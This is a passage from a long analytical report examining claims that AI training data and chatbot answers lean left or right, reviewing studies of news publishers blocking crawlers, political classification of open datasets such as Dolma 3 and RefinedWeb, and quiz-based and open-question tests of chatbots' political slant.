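Blocking may depend on the type of publisher rather than its politics. In Fletcher's count for the Reuters Institute, 57 percent of print publications blocked OpenAI at the end of 2023, compared with 48 percent of broadcasters and 31 percent of outlets that began online. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2026) found that about 75 percent of 30 leading newspaper publishers had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. The rate was below 60 percent for the 500 largest news sites and below 10 percent for top retailers.

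Conservative newspapers block crawlers, as other newspapers do. Tobitt lists the New York Post, the Wall Street Journal, the Daily Mail and the Telegraph among the sites that block every crawler in BuzzStream's count, alongside the New York Times and the BBC. The sites that allow every crawler include Fox News, GB News and the Drudge Report, but also Politico and the Independent.

Print ownership can't be the whole explanation, though. The conservative outlets on the list of complete blockers are newspapers, while the list also includes left-leaning sites that began online, such as HuffPost and BuzzFeed, so politics may still matter outside print. But these are only a few well-known outlets. Settling the point would require comparing left and right outlets of the same size, medium and reliability, which none of the three large studies does.

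An outlet's size is also related to its politics. The outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check have an average lean of +1.0, slightly right of center. Weighted by search traffic, the average in the study by Zhou and colleagues is slightly left of center. The large outlets in these ratings must therefore lean further left than the small ones. If large outlets block crawlers more often for nonpolitical reasons, such as having staff to monitor crawler traffic, the pool of outlets that remain open to crawlers will still move right.

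Legal budgets are harder to assess because none of these studies measures them, but the commercial motive is clear. The Telegraph's head of search optimization told BuzzStream that publishers block because AI companies offer "almost no value exchange". Publishers on both sides of the political spectrum have sued AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, and Dow Jones, which publishes the Wall Street Journal, sued Perplexity in 2024. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in September 2025 that the Journal and the New York Post admitted OpenAI's crawlers but refused others, a difference they attribute to licensing. BuzzStream later found that both papers refused OpenAI too, so either the files changed or one of the counts is wrong.

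Zhao and Berman estimate that large publishers lost about 7 percent of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking crawlers, although the effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. They found no loss among sites ranked 101st to 500th. Smaller outlets thus seem to have had less to lose by blocking, so they may have left their sites open more from inattention than from a deliberate choice.

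Some robots.txt rules don't reflect an outlet's own decision. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany and traced each refusal of AI training to whoever wrote it. Default settings from website platforms and hosting companies accounted for 15 to 78 percent of the refusals, depending on the country. When a platform left the choice to site owners, at most 2.1 percent turned the refusal on. The study covered ordinary European websites, so these percentages don't carry over to American news outlets.

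In American local news, the owner of a chain can play a similar role. The three reputable sites with the longest block lists in the study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, at 54 agents each, are two Arkansas newspapers and one in Chattanooga, all owned by WEHCO Media. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* quotes a Nieman Lab analysis that found that more than 340 local news sites limit the Internet Archive's access and that five large companies own many of them. The Internet Archive isn't an AI company, but the same owners can set AI rules in the same way. Blocking by hundreds of newspapers may result from only a few dozen decisions, and a policy change at two or three chains could noticeably shift the national figures.

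The tilt exists under all of these explanations. A blocked crawler can't read a center-left newspaper whether the owner objected on principle, wanted a license fee or never looked at the file. But the explanations do affect how long the tilt is likely to last. If the cause is commercial, licensing deals could close the gap quickly, and conservative outlets could start blocking as soon as they think their archives are worth money.

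### Whether the ratings are sound

The large studies all rely on MBFC's ratings of outlets' reliability and political lean. Its reliability ratings broadly agree with those of other raters. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compares six sets of expert ratings of news sites and finds that they generally correlate highly. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) compares NewsGuard, a commercial rating service, with a list merged from nine sources, including MBFC. The two have 1,677 sites in common, and their agreement on which of these are unreliable has a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

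Agreement among raters can't rule out a bias they share, and conservative critics allege such a bias. In 2026 the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog group, criticized Google after Gemini named Ad Fontes Media, Wikipedia and several fact-checkers as guides to reliability. The group had calculated that Ad Fontes, another rating firm, gives left-leaning outlets an average reliability score of 64 percent and right-leaning ones 32 percent. It also objects that Wikipedia's list of sources rates 84 percent of left-leaning outlets "generally reliable" but rates Fox News and the New York Post poorly. MBFC, which the group's article doesn't discuss, rates the Media Research Center strongly right-biased and "Mixed" for factual reporting.

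Average ratings could differ between left- and right-leaning outlets because the raters are biased or because the outlets themselves differ. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* argues for the second explanation, suggesting that right-leaning media may have less reporting on subjects outside politics. It also complains that Ad Fontes's critics count outlets from the middle of its chart as left or right. ScienceBlog's *Fact-Checker Bias Claims Debunked* describes a Complexity Science Hub study of more than 11,000 news sources in nine countries, which found no evidence that NewsGuard discriminates against conservative outlets in choosing or scoring them. The study's lead author, Jula Lühring, attributes the low scores to the many right-wing American sites that don't follow professional editorial practices.

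Some conservative journalists partly agree. In interviews for Columbia Journalism Review's *Conservative newswork*, many said the mainstream press unfairly judges them by association with the fringe. Many also said they saw few conservative outlets besides their own as high-quality news sources.

A more practical weakness of MBFC's labels is that they change. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022) records a "Mixed" factual rating for Fox News. By August 2026, Media Bias/Fact Check's *Fox News (foxnews.com)* rated it "Low" and called it a questionable source. Under the rules Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used, an outlet like Fox would belong to neither group with a "Mixed" rating and could count as a misinformation site with a "Low" one. Reclassifying one outlet barely affects a percentage of outlets, but Fox is large enough for the change to matter a great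 deal in any index weighted by traffic.

MBFC's method has also changed. According to *News consumption and social media regulations policy* (2021), MBFC then calculated an outlet's bias score by averaging four marks, including one for facts and sourcing. Poor sourcing therefore made an outlet look more politically extreme. The current formula for lean uses different components, but a study comparing lean with factual quality would mix the two if it relied on older scores.

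Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 websites by audience, without relying on MBFC. They used earlier research that had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. The scale runs from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). Of the sites between −0.5 and 0.5, 18.5 percent blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3 percent of those further left and 7.0 percent of those further right. Sites in the middle still block most often, but the difference between left and right nearly disappears.

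This doesn't refute the figures of 19.6 percent for left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent for right-leaning ones, because the Twitter sample includes many sites that aren't news outlets. The sample's middle group is also broad enough to include a newspaper that Democrats share more than twice as often as Republicans do, and center-left papers like that are among the heaviest blockers. But moderate outlets block more than partisan ones under both measures. So far, only analyses using MBFC's labels and small surveys of well-known sites have found that the left blocks more than the right.

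## The case that the training data leans left

Most of the blocking studies measure who may collect text, and few look at what developers collected. Other researchers have counted the political documents in the datasets. In most of their counts, more text came from the left than from the right.

The broadest count comes from Tanise Ceron, Dmitry Nikolaev, Dominik Stammbach and Debora Nozza, who compared six English-language datasets in 2026. Four were used to train Olmo 3. Its pretraining used Dolma 3, the main dataset, and Dolmino 3, a smaller, more strictly filtered one for the final stage. Its post-training used a set of example conversations for supervised fine-tuning and a set of paired better and worse answers. The other two datasets are RefinedWeb, built for the Falcon models from Abu Dhabi, and The Pile, an older collection of web pages, books, papers and code.

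All six contain more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. These are the ratios for four of them:

| Dataset | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Left share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 1.77 | 64% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.27 | 69% |
| The Pile | 2.55 | 72% |
| Olmo 3 fine-tuning set | 6.28 | 86% |

If these figures are even roughly right, "skewed toward conservative material" is a poor description of the datasets. The reliability of the figures depends mainly on the software that did the labeling.

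### How the documents got their labels

Ceron and colleagues worked from random samples because classifying 100,000 documents took about a day on one high-end graphics processor. They used two open LLMs, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, to label each document left, neutral or right. They prompted the models to weigh partisan vocabulary, the policy positions a document supports, and which sides of an issue it covers or leaves out. If one model labeled a document neutral and the other labeled it left or right, they used the left or right label. If one labeled it left and the other right, they used Gemma's label.

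To see how often the models were wrong, the researchers hired two annotators with postgraduate degrees in fields such as political science to rate news articles from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right). A third annotator settled disagreements. The test set had 1,148 left-leaning articles, 1,148 neutral ones and 627 right-leaning ones. Qwen's results on it were:

| Annotators' label | Articles Qwen labeled the same way | Share of Qwen's uses of this label that were correct |
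|---|---|---|
| Left | 51% | 86% |
| Neutral | 90% | 61% |
| Right | 73% | 81% |

Gemma's results were similar. Each model alone missed about half of the left-leaning articles, mostly by calling them neutral, but only 27 to 32 percent of the right-leaning ones. With Qwen's error rates, a collection with equal numbers of left and right articles would appear to lean right. Combining the two models should recover some of the missed articles, but the misses are still a reason to think the true left-to-right ratios are higher than the measured ones.

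False alarms are a bigger worry. Neutral documents vastly outnumber political ones in a web dataset, so even a small error rate could produce a large part of the "political" total. Qwen labeled about 10 percent of the neutral news articles as left or right. The rate must be lower for recipes and computer code, but a test on news articles can't show how much lower. On the test set, Qwen wrongly labeled about 93 articles left and 105 right. If false alarms on web pages split as evenly, they would pull the ratios toward one to one and hide some of the lean. If pages about topics like recycling or diversity tend to be mislabeled as left, the false alarms would exaggerate the lean.

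Party names can also sway how LLMs rate political text. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated an experiment in which human coders had rated political statements with party names attached. The human coders had shown bias only toward statements from extreme parties, while the LLMs also showed it toward statements from center-left and center-right parties. A document that often mentions Republicans or Democrats may therefore get its label partly from the party name.

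The choice of model and prompt also matters. Ceron and colleagues tried 14 prompts, and the score of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranged from 0.51 to 0.72 (1 is perfect) depending on the wording. They chose a prompt that performed well across several models, which makes it less likely that the result is due to the prompt's wording.

### Most documents aren't political

Political text was rare in the datasets for Olmo 2, which the same project studied in an earlier round. Of 299,915 documents sampled from the main pretraining mix, the classifier labeled 12,790 left, 4,644 right, and the other 94 percent neutral. In the fine-tuning set, it labeled more than 98 percent neutral. That round used a different classifier, so its ratios aren't comparable with those for Olmo 3.

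Most of the documents counted as neutral are about subjects other than politics. In the newer round, the researchers sorted 30,000 neutral documents, 5,000 from each dataset, into 100 topics. The largest groups included casual conversation, Python programming, arithmetic and cancer research. A group on government and elections had 658 documents, or about 2 percent.

A left lean in a small part of a dataset could still shape how a model discusses politics, since that part contains the political arguments. Ceron and colleagues assume this when they set the neutral documents aside, and they report that the stances in the data closely match those in the models' answers. But they count documents rather than words, so a long essay counts the same as a short post. They also can't say how much a model learns about politics from text that takes no side.

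The political documents don't come mainly from the kind of outlet that PSG sampled, either. In the Olmo 2 data, the blogging platforms BlogSpot and WordPress supplied more political documents than any news site. Among the 25 largest sources in the main mix, established news outlets accounted for 11 percent of left-leaning documents and 7 percent of right-leaning ones. The Guardian and HuffPost were the largest on the left. On the right, National Review, the Telegraph and the Spectator were less prominent than Townhall and the discussion forum FreeRepublic.

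*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about models in general. It notes that journalists in many Western countries lean left and that research has found some left-leaning bias in Wikipedia, but says neither is likely to explain the mild left lean of models before post-training. News, Wikipedia and academic papers probably make up only a small part of those models' training data, and blogs and social media probably make up much more.

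### Counting by outlet

PSG sorted outlets by political lean and looked at which crawlers each one allows. The closest equivalent for a dataset is to sort outlets the same way and count the documents from each side. Ceron and colleagues do this in an appendix to check their classifier.

The researchers classified each outlet in their hand-labeled collection of news articles as left-leaning if it had more left articles than right ones, ignoring neutral articles, and as right-leaning otherwise. They then matched the resulting 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning outlets to the web addresses in three datasets.

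| Dataset | Documents from left-leaning outlets | Documents from right-leaning outlets | Left share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 85.9% |
| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 84.6% |
| Dolmino 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 79.9% |

In Dolma 3, left-leaning outlets supply more than five documents for every one from a right-leaning outlet. This appears to directly contradict PSG's headline, and more strongly than the classifier's 1.77 does.

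Much of the gap comes from the list of outlets, though. It has 74 left-leaning outlets and 20 right-leaning ones, so the left would supply 79 percent of the documents if every outlet supplied the same number. On average, a left-leaning outlet supplies about 1.65 times as many documents as a right-leaning one in RefinedWeb, 1.5 times as many in Dolma 3 and nearly the same number in Dolmino 3. It is hard to say whether the 74-to-20 split reflects American media or just the articles that someone happened to collect. The outlets in Media Bias/Fact Check's much larger database lean slightly right on average, which suggests that a longer list would include many more small conservative sites.

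The labeling rule also counts some centrist outlets as partisan. An outlet with 90 neutral articles, six left ones and four right ones is labeled left-leaning, just as an activist site would be. PSG would put many such outlets in its center-left or nonpartisan groups. The researchers found the left's lead statistically significant in all three datasets, but their test assumes the outlets' labels are correct.

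This check may also not be fully independent of the classifier. The appendix calls it a classifier-free estimate, but one passage says it covers only documents the classifier had labeled left or right, while another says the shares cover all documents, including neutral ones. If the classifier did select the documents, its errors affect this count too.

Even with those problems, the result weakens PSG's case. Dolma 3 includes pages crawled more than a year after publishers began to block GPTBot, yet left-leaning outlets on this list still supply far more of its text than right-leaning ones.

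### Studies of other datasets

Google built the C4 dataset from a single Common Crawl release and used it in training several of its early language models. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examines C4's text on 15 politically sensitive topics. The researchers had an LLM label documents from the viewpoints of several invented personas, presumably so that no single viewpoint would decide the result. They also used equivalence tests, which check whether a difference is small enough to count as balance. An ordinary test that finds no difference doesn't show that the text is balanced.

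C4 leaned clearly left on social and cultural topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, and was fairly balanced on economic ones. All of its text dates from before AI companies had crawlers for publishers to block, so blocking can't have caused its lean.

Supreme Court cases offer another way to measure political content, because they address specific questions that divide the parties. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) builds on a survey about 32 cases. In one case, 77.4 percent of Republicans but only 29 percent of Democrats agreed with the Court's decision against state bans on in-person religious gatherings during the pandemic. For each case, the researchers searched five open datasets (Dolma, RedPajama, OSCAR, C4 and The Pile) for documents with relevant keywords. A search for terms related to lethal injection,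 for example, found 206 documents in Dolma. An LLM then scored each document from 1 to 5 on how strongly it supported the Court's ruling.

People also scored 80 documents, and the rank correlation between their scores and the LLM's was 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order. Leaving out a random fifth of the documents did not significantly change the measured leanings. The method is more precise about what it measures than a general label of "left" or "right". But Xu and colleagues used it to compare datasets with models and survey respondents, and their main results don't include a left-to-right ratio. Their study shows that political views in a dataset can be measured issue by issue, but it is weaker support for the claim that the datasets lean left.

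### How both findings can hold

PSG Consulting's access rates and these dataset counts can both be right, because a skew in permissions does not have to produce a majority in the data. The reported access rates are roughly 40 percent for center-left outlets and 80 percent for far-right ones. If crawlers collect pages in proportion to those rates, and center-left outlets publish four times as many pages as far-right ones, center-left pages would still outnumber far-right pages two to one in the collected text.

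The same arithmetic works for any starting point:

collected ratio = published ratio × (0.40 / 0.80)

At these rates, blocking halves whatever advantage the center-left had. The data would tip to the right only if center-left outlets originally published less than twice as much as far-right ones. Blocking could therefore move the supply to the right, as PSG says, and still leave developers with data that leans left, as Ceron and colleagues say.

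News outlets are only one source of political text, which shrinks the effect further. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 political pages, 100 come from news outlets and split 80 to 20 in favor of the left. The other 900 come from blogs, forums and advocacy groups that don't block crawlers, and they split 540 to 360, also in favor of the left. The left's overall advantage is 620 to 380, or 1.63 to one. If the same access rates apply to the news pages, 32 left-leaning and 16 right-leaning ones remain. This halves the left's advantage among news pages, but its overall advantage only falls to 572 to 376, or 1.52 to one.

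These numbers are invented, although a news share of about a tenth is close to what Ceron and colleagues found among the largest sources in the Olmo 2 data. The example also treats every page as equally important. If developers favor news because it is well written, or if models learn more from it than from a blog post, losing news pages would matter more than it does in this example.

### Whether the newest dataset shows the effect of blocking

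Arranged by age, the three large pretraining datasets show a trend that PSG might welcome.

| Dataset | Dates of its Common Crawl text | Left-to-right ratio | How the developers chose the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 2013 to 2020 | 2.55 | 22 sources, with Common Crawl text only about 18% of the total |
| RefinedWeb | 2008 to February 2023 | 2.27 | Web pages only, simple rules, no Wikipedia |
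| Dolma 3 | mid-2013 to December 2024 | 1.77 | Web pages, papers and code, sorted by topic and quality |

*Dated Data* (2024), which traces how recent the knowledge in various models is, provides the dates for the first two, and *Olmo 3* provides those for Dolma 3. Websites rushed to block AI crawlers after OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023. Only Dolma 3 contains text from after that rush, and it has the lowest ratio.

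Blocking would need to have a very large effect to explain the whole drop. Most of the crawls in Dolma 3 predate August 2023. Suppose that a quarter of its political documents come from later crawls, and that the rest have the same ratio as RefinedWeb. To bring the total down to 1.77, the later quarter would need a ratio of about 0.9, a slight lean to the right. If half the documents came from later crawls, that half would need a ratio of 1.4. It is hard for blocking by news outlets alone to produce changes that large when so much of the political text comes from blogging platforms.

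Differences in curation are at least as plausible an explanation. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) say they avoided quality classifiers because they feared adding bias. They relied instead on rules about length, repetition and symbols, and on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains aimed at adult and fraudulent sites. They also removed Wikipedia and other sources that developers usually add separately. The Olmo 3 team, by contrast, used classifiers to decide how much of each topic and quality level to keep. The Pile gets most of its text from sources other than Common Crawl. Any of these decisions could change the balance between left and right.

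Strict filtering seems to have favored the left in the Olmo 2 data. With the same classifier, the main pretraining mix had 2.75 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one, and the more strictly filtered Dolmino set had 3.1. Almost all of Dolmino's right-leaning text came from blogs, while its left-leaning text included more established news outlets and Wikipedia. The filters in Dolma 3 may not have had the same effect, but a gap between datasets with different filters can't be attributed to blocking.

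A fairer test would follow one dataset over time. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did this with FineWeb, a cleaned English version of Common Crawl. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with a "high" factual rating fell from 0.46 to 0.26 percent. The share from strongly partisan sites rose on both sides, from 19.3 to 24.8 percent on the right and from 18.9 to 22.4 percent on the left. (The partisan shares must use a narrower base than all of FineWeb, since nearly half of an English web dataset can't plausibly come from such sites.)

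On these figures, the left-to-right ratio among strongly partisan sites fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.90, which is the direction PSG would predict. But in the same paper's discussion section, which compares the periods before and after 2023, the partisan left grew more than the partisan right (54.6 percent versus 43.5 percent). Both sets of figures show a decline of the middle, which fits the finding that moderate outlets block most. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the changes, and over five years outlets could also have closed, launched or changed how much they publish.

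Nobody seems to have applied the same political classifier and filters to Common Crawl releases from just before and well after August 2023. That comparison would be more decisive, and the releases are public.

### What counts as left

A count of left-leaning documents depends on where the counter places the political center. Ceron and colleagues' prompt defines left as a clear bias toward "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and gives "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning vocabulary, with "death tax" as its conservative counterpart. But "estate tax" is the tax's legal name, so a guide to inheritance law would use it throughout. The model would have to determine from the rest of the text that the guide isn't political.

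Breaking the label down by issue makes it less mysterious. The researchers also classified whether documents support or oppose eight policies. These are the figures for RefinedWeb:

| Policy | Support | Oppose | Share on the side coded as left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 839 | 217 | 79% |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality, LGBTQ rights) | 2,044 | 641 | 76% |
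| Liberal economic policy (free markets, deregulation) | 397 | 1,153 | 74% |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts, debt reduction) | 287 | 689 | 71% |
| Expanded welfare state | 658 | 310 | 68% |
| Open foreign policy | 475 | 307 | 61% |
| Law and order | 705 | 919 | 57% |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 | 280 | 54% |

In a test on hand-labeled documents, roughly three-quarters of the stances the classifier assigned were correct, so small differences in the table mean little. The broad pattern is still informative. RefinedWeb leans heavily left on the environment and civil rights and is close to balanced on crime and migration.

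Some of this lean comes from positions that many conservatives share. A page in favor of cleaner rivers or equal pay counts as left-leaning, and few people write pages against either. The lean in the economic rows is harder to explain this way, and it conflicts with the finding that C4 is fairly balanced on economic topics. The two projects define their topics differently and use different labeling methods, which may be enough to explain the conflict.

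The definition of "left-leaning" matters most for the fine-tuning set. Its ratio is high, at 6.28, but very little of the set is political, and the topics that stand out include stereotypes, inclusive language and respectful treatment of different groups. Many of these documents are sample conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. A classifier that treats concern about discrimination as left-leaning will label a refusal to write a racist joke as left. Some conservatives would accept that label and object to the training, while others would say the refusal isn't political.

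Labeling whole sites produces yet another result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found left and right nearly equal in the strongly partisan part of FineWeb when they used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of outlets. Under such ratings, every page from a right-leaning outlet counts as right-leaning, even a weather report that a document classifier would label neutral. Labels based on who shares a site also broaden what counts as right-leaning. When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used those labels, the word pairs that most distinguished right-leaning sites included "Jesus" with "God" and "Faith" with "God". A church website shared mainly by Republicans counts as right-leaning by that method, though a classifier looking for policy positions could easily label its sermons neutral.

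### English text and open data

Nearly all of this evidence concerns English text and American politics, a focus that the available research tools encourage. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) gathered 12 public datasets with political labels, all in English and about the United States. A position that counts as left-wing in the United States may be ordinary conservatism in Denmark, and nobody can infer from these counts how a multilingual model's German or Hindi training text leans.

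The argument also extrapolates from open datasets to commercial ones. Ceron and colleagues argue that their results plausibly extend to other models because most developers start from similar web crawls, unless their filtering differs substantially. This is reasonable, but ratios vary even among datasets that start from Common Crawl, ranging from 1.77 to 2.55 across Dolma 3, RefinedWeb and The Pile. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic also add text from their own crawlers, which many publishers treat differently from Common Crawl's CCBot, and some companies add licensed archives that no open dataset contains.

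Dolma 3 is also dated, since its newest crawl is from December 2024, almost two years before the leading chatbots of late 2026. Blocking would affect a company that trains mostly on new pages sooner than the Olmo team, which could draw on more than a decade of archived text. PSG's concern is therefore more plausible for future commercial models than for any dataset that researchers have been able to examine.

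## The case that chatbots' answers lean left

Many conservatives believe that chatbots lean left, regardless of what crawlers can collect. *The Algorithmic Tilt* (2026), an opinion piece in RealClearPolitics, makes the usual argument that AI systems repeat the outlook of mainstream news outlets, elite universities and online encyclopedias, which it says have all drifted toward one progressive worldview. It offers no data. Like PSG, it assumes that a model reflects the text it learned from, and the two disagree only about which way that text leans. But researchers can test a chatbot's answers without knowing where they come from, and most who have done so found that the answers lean left.

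### Four measures combined

David Rozado ran four tests on 20 chatbots for *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, which the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, published in January 2025.

One test compares their vocabulary with that of Congress. Rozado drew up a list of 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats use far more than Republicans do, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and a second list of 1,000 that Republicans favor, such as "illegal immigrants" and "job creators". The chatbots then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and Rozado compared how often the phrases turned up:

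score = JSD(chatbot, Democrats) − JSD(chatbot, Republicans)

JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows as they become more different. A negative score means that a chatbot's phrasing is closer to the Democrats', and every chatbot's score was negative.

To check the method, Rozado counted partisan phrases in a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated at 0.80 with media bias ratings from the company AllSides. That is good evidence that the method puts outlets in the right order, but it doesn't show that a score of zero is politically neutral. Rozado points out that phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than "balanced budget", in which case ordinary writing would look somewhat Democratic.

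The other three tests don't depend on vocabulary. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, labeled most of the chatbots' policy recommendations left-leaning rather than centrist or right-leaning. It also rated how warmly the chatbots wrote about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and gave higher ratings to the text about those on the left. Finally, the chatbots took three political quizzes ten times each and scored, on average, left of center on both economic and social questions.

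Rozado put the four results on a common scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged them. Zero on this scale is therefore the average of the models tested, not the political center. The ranking shows which chatbots lean more than others, but only the separate tests can show whether they lean left at all. The least slanted included a small Google model and xAI's Grok. Ranked from least to most slanted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came sixth, GPT-4o seventeenth, and two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 last.

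### What a political quiz can show

Quizzes are the easiest of these tests to run and the most common. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a retest of five mainstream chatbots and two conservative ones, Arya from the social network Gab and Truth Search from Truth Social. The researchers used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and the Pew Research Center's 16-question typology quiz. They asked each question three times in fresh chats and kept the most frequent answer. They copied the wording of a 2024 study by Rozado so they could compare results over time.

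The mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of center, and there was no sign that most of them had moved right to please the Trump administration. Grok had moved right on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya scored at the conservative end of both quizzes, though it changed its answer to 42.5 percent of the questions when they were repeated.

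When a chatbot declined to answer, the researchers told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Most chose one after one or two reminders, but Gemini never did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused much more often than the model before it, and its answers sometimes included a note that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the researchers insisted. Answers obtained this way are weak evidence of what a user would read after asking an ordinary question about taxes.

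Quizzes are much better at detecting change in a chatbot than at measuring how far it is from neutral. If a new version of Grok answers identically worded questions differently, something about Grok has changed, even if nobody agrees on what the quiz measures. But the measured distance from neutral depends on which statements the quiz's designers chose and where they put the center. The contradictory results for Grok show how much the choice of quiz can matter.

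### Short answers to open questions

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a *Washington Post* test without multiple-choice questions. The newspaper asked six models more than two dozen political questions from a study by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

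OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It favored abolishing the Electoral College and adopting single-payer health care. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the left-only share was 70 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50 percent for Arya, 43 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 percent for Grok 4.3 and 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The percentages fit a total of 30 questions, so Claude and Grok differ by one answer, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini by 22.

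The *Post* asked every question five times to see whether the answers were stable. An OpenAI model classified the repeated answers, agreeing with the reporter in 98 percent of cases, and the shares of left and right arguments changed little. But OpenAI told the newspaper it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google said it couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers.

Anthropic objected that people rarely use Claude this way and that Claude normally has more room for context. The word limit can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93 percent of the time. A better defense is that the *Post* used the developers' programming interface and replaced the companies' instructions with its own. Anthropic instructs Claude to be balanced on political questions in its public app, so people using the app may get more balanced answers than the *Post* did.

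The results are also hard to explain by training data alone. Gemini went from the bottom of Rozado's ranking to the most balanced model in the *Post*'s test in about a year and a half, while Arya, which Gab advertises as built on conservative principles, gave left-only answers half the time. The tests differ, but a change in what crawlers could reach is unlikely to explain Gemini's shift.

The Dartmouth and Stanford researchers had earlier asked roughly 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of chatbots' answers. Respondents preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views, according to Schaul. Like Republicans, many Democrats saw a left slant in most of the models, which makes the finding harder to dismiss as a conservative complaint.

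### The evidence conservative groups cite

In April 2026, Fox News' *Researchers discover AI can influence opinions on politics* covered a report from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials. Report author Matthew Burtell told Fox that "what we found was a general ideological bias" across models. The report Fox described matches *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a policy brief that compiles earlier studies and contains no new test.

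The brief's strongest figure is that 23 of 24 LLMs leaned left across 11 political quizzes; the exception was a model deliberately trained to lean right. That result comes from Rozado's 2024 study, which Brookings also used as its baseline. Several of the best-known findings in this debate therefore come from one researcher or reuse his methods, so they provide less independent confirmation than the number of citations suggests. The *Post*'s test is more valuable because it has a different design.

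Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to make the largest developers publish their intended values and the results of their tests for ideological neutrality. They also think companies should disclose their training data sources. PSG wants more transparency too, but it expects disclosure to reveal the opposite slant.

The Media Research Center relies more on individual examples, several of which Fox News reported in spring 2026. In one, from January, ChatGPT denied that anyone had assassinated Charlie Kirk, the conservative activist killed in September 2025. That is a serious error, but a model that was trained on text from before the killing and didn't search the web could make the same error about a victim of any politics.

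In a more telling example, Fox asked chatbots for the latest major developments involving Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, shortly after publishing a story on offensive posts from his old Reddit account. Gemini listed four favorable developments before vaguely mentioning his online past. ChatGPT mentioned the posts mainly as material for Republican attacks, and Claude left out the recent controversies. Grok credited the Fox story.

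This is a fair complaint about four answers to one question, though part of it was that chatbots had ignored Fox's own story. The example also complicates PSG's argument, because Fox News allowed every crawler in BuzzStream's survey. Claude did cite an older Fox report on Platner, but three of the four answers still left out the new story.

MRC Free Speech America (2025), a branch of the Media Research Center, publicized a more systematic test by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a right-leaning think tank. Chatbots rated left-leaning think tanks above right-leaning ones for research quality (4.4 against 3) and moral integrity (3.8 against 2.8). AEI was one of the institutions rated, so it had a stake in the result. As with ratings of news outlets, the gap could also reflect real differences between the institutions. MRC Free Speech America's other examples include its complaint that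 ChatGPT blamed Republicans for government shutdowns in both 2013 and 2025. These examples can't show how often chatbots err the other way, because the group collects only left-leaning errors.

### Which sources the chatbots cite

When a chatbot searches the web, it usually lists the pages it used, so researchers can count how often it cites each outlet. Burtell and Mahmood cite an audit in which right-leaning outlets received less than 1 percent of the news citations in AI answers. They also cite research in which AI models rated right-leaning outlets as less reliable than left-leaning ones with similar scores from fact-checkers.

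This figure can be consistent with the rightward shift that Aral, Li and Zuo found in Google's AI Overviews, because it is a share of all news citations, while theirs compares AI Overviews with ordinary Google search. If ordinary search gave right-leaning outlets 0.5% of its links and AI Overviews gave them 0.9%, AI Overviews would lean further right than search but still cite almost no conservative media. Zhou and colleagues found that visits to news sites from AI services differ little in average lean from visits from search engines.

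A list of sources is also a poor guide to what an answer argues. According to Brookings, Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets for every quiz question, yet Pew's quiz placed it on the "outsider left". It runs on Perplexity's technology, and Truth Social seems to have changed which outlets appear under the answers without changing the answers much. Many of the cited articles had little to do with the question. For a question about public broadcasting, Truth Search cited stories on the January 6th Committee and the Chinese Communist Party.

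### The federal order on "woke AI"

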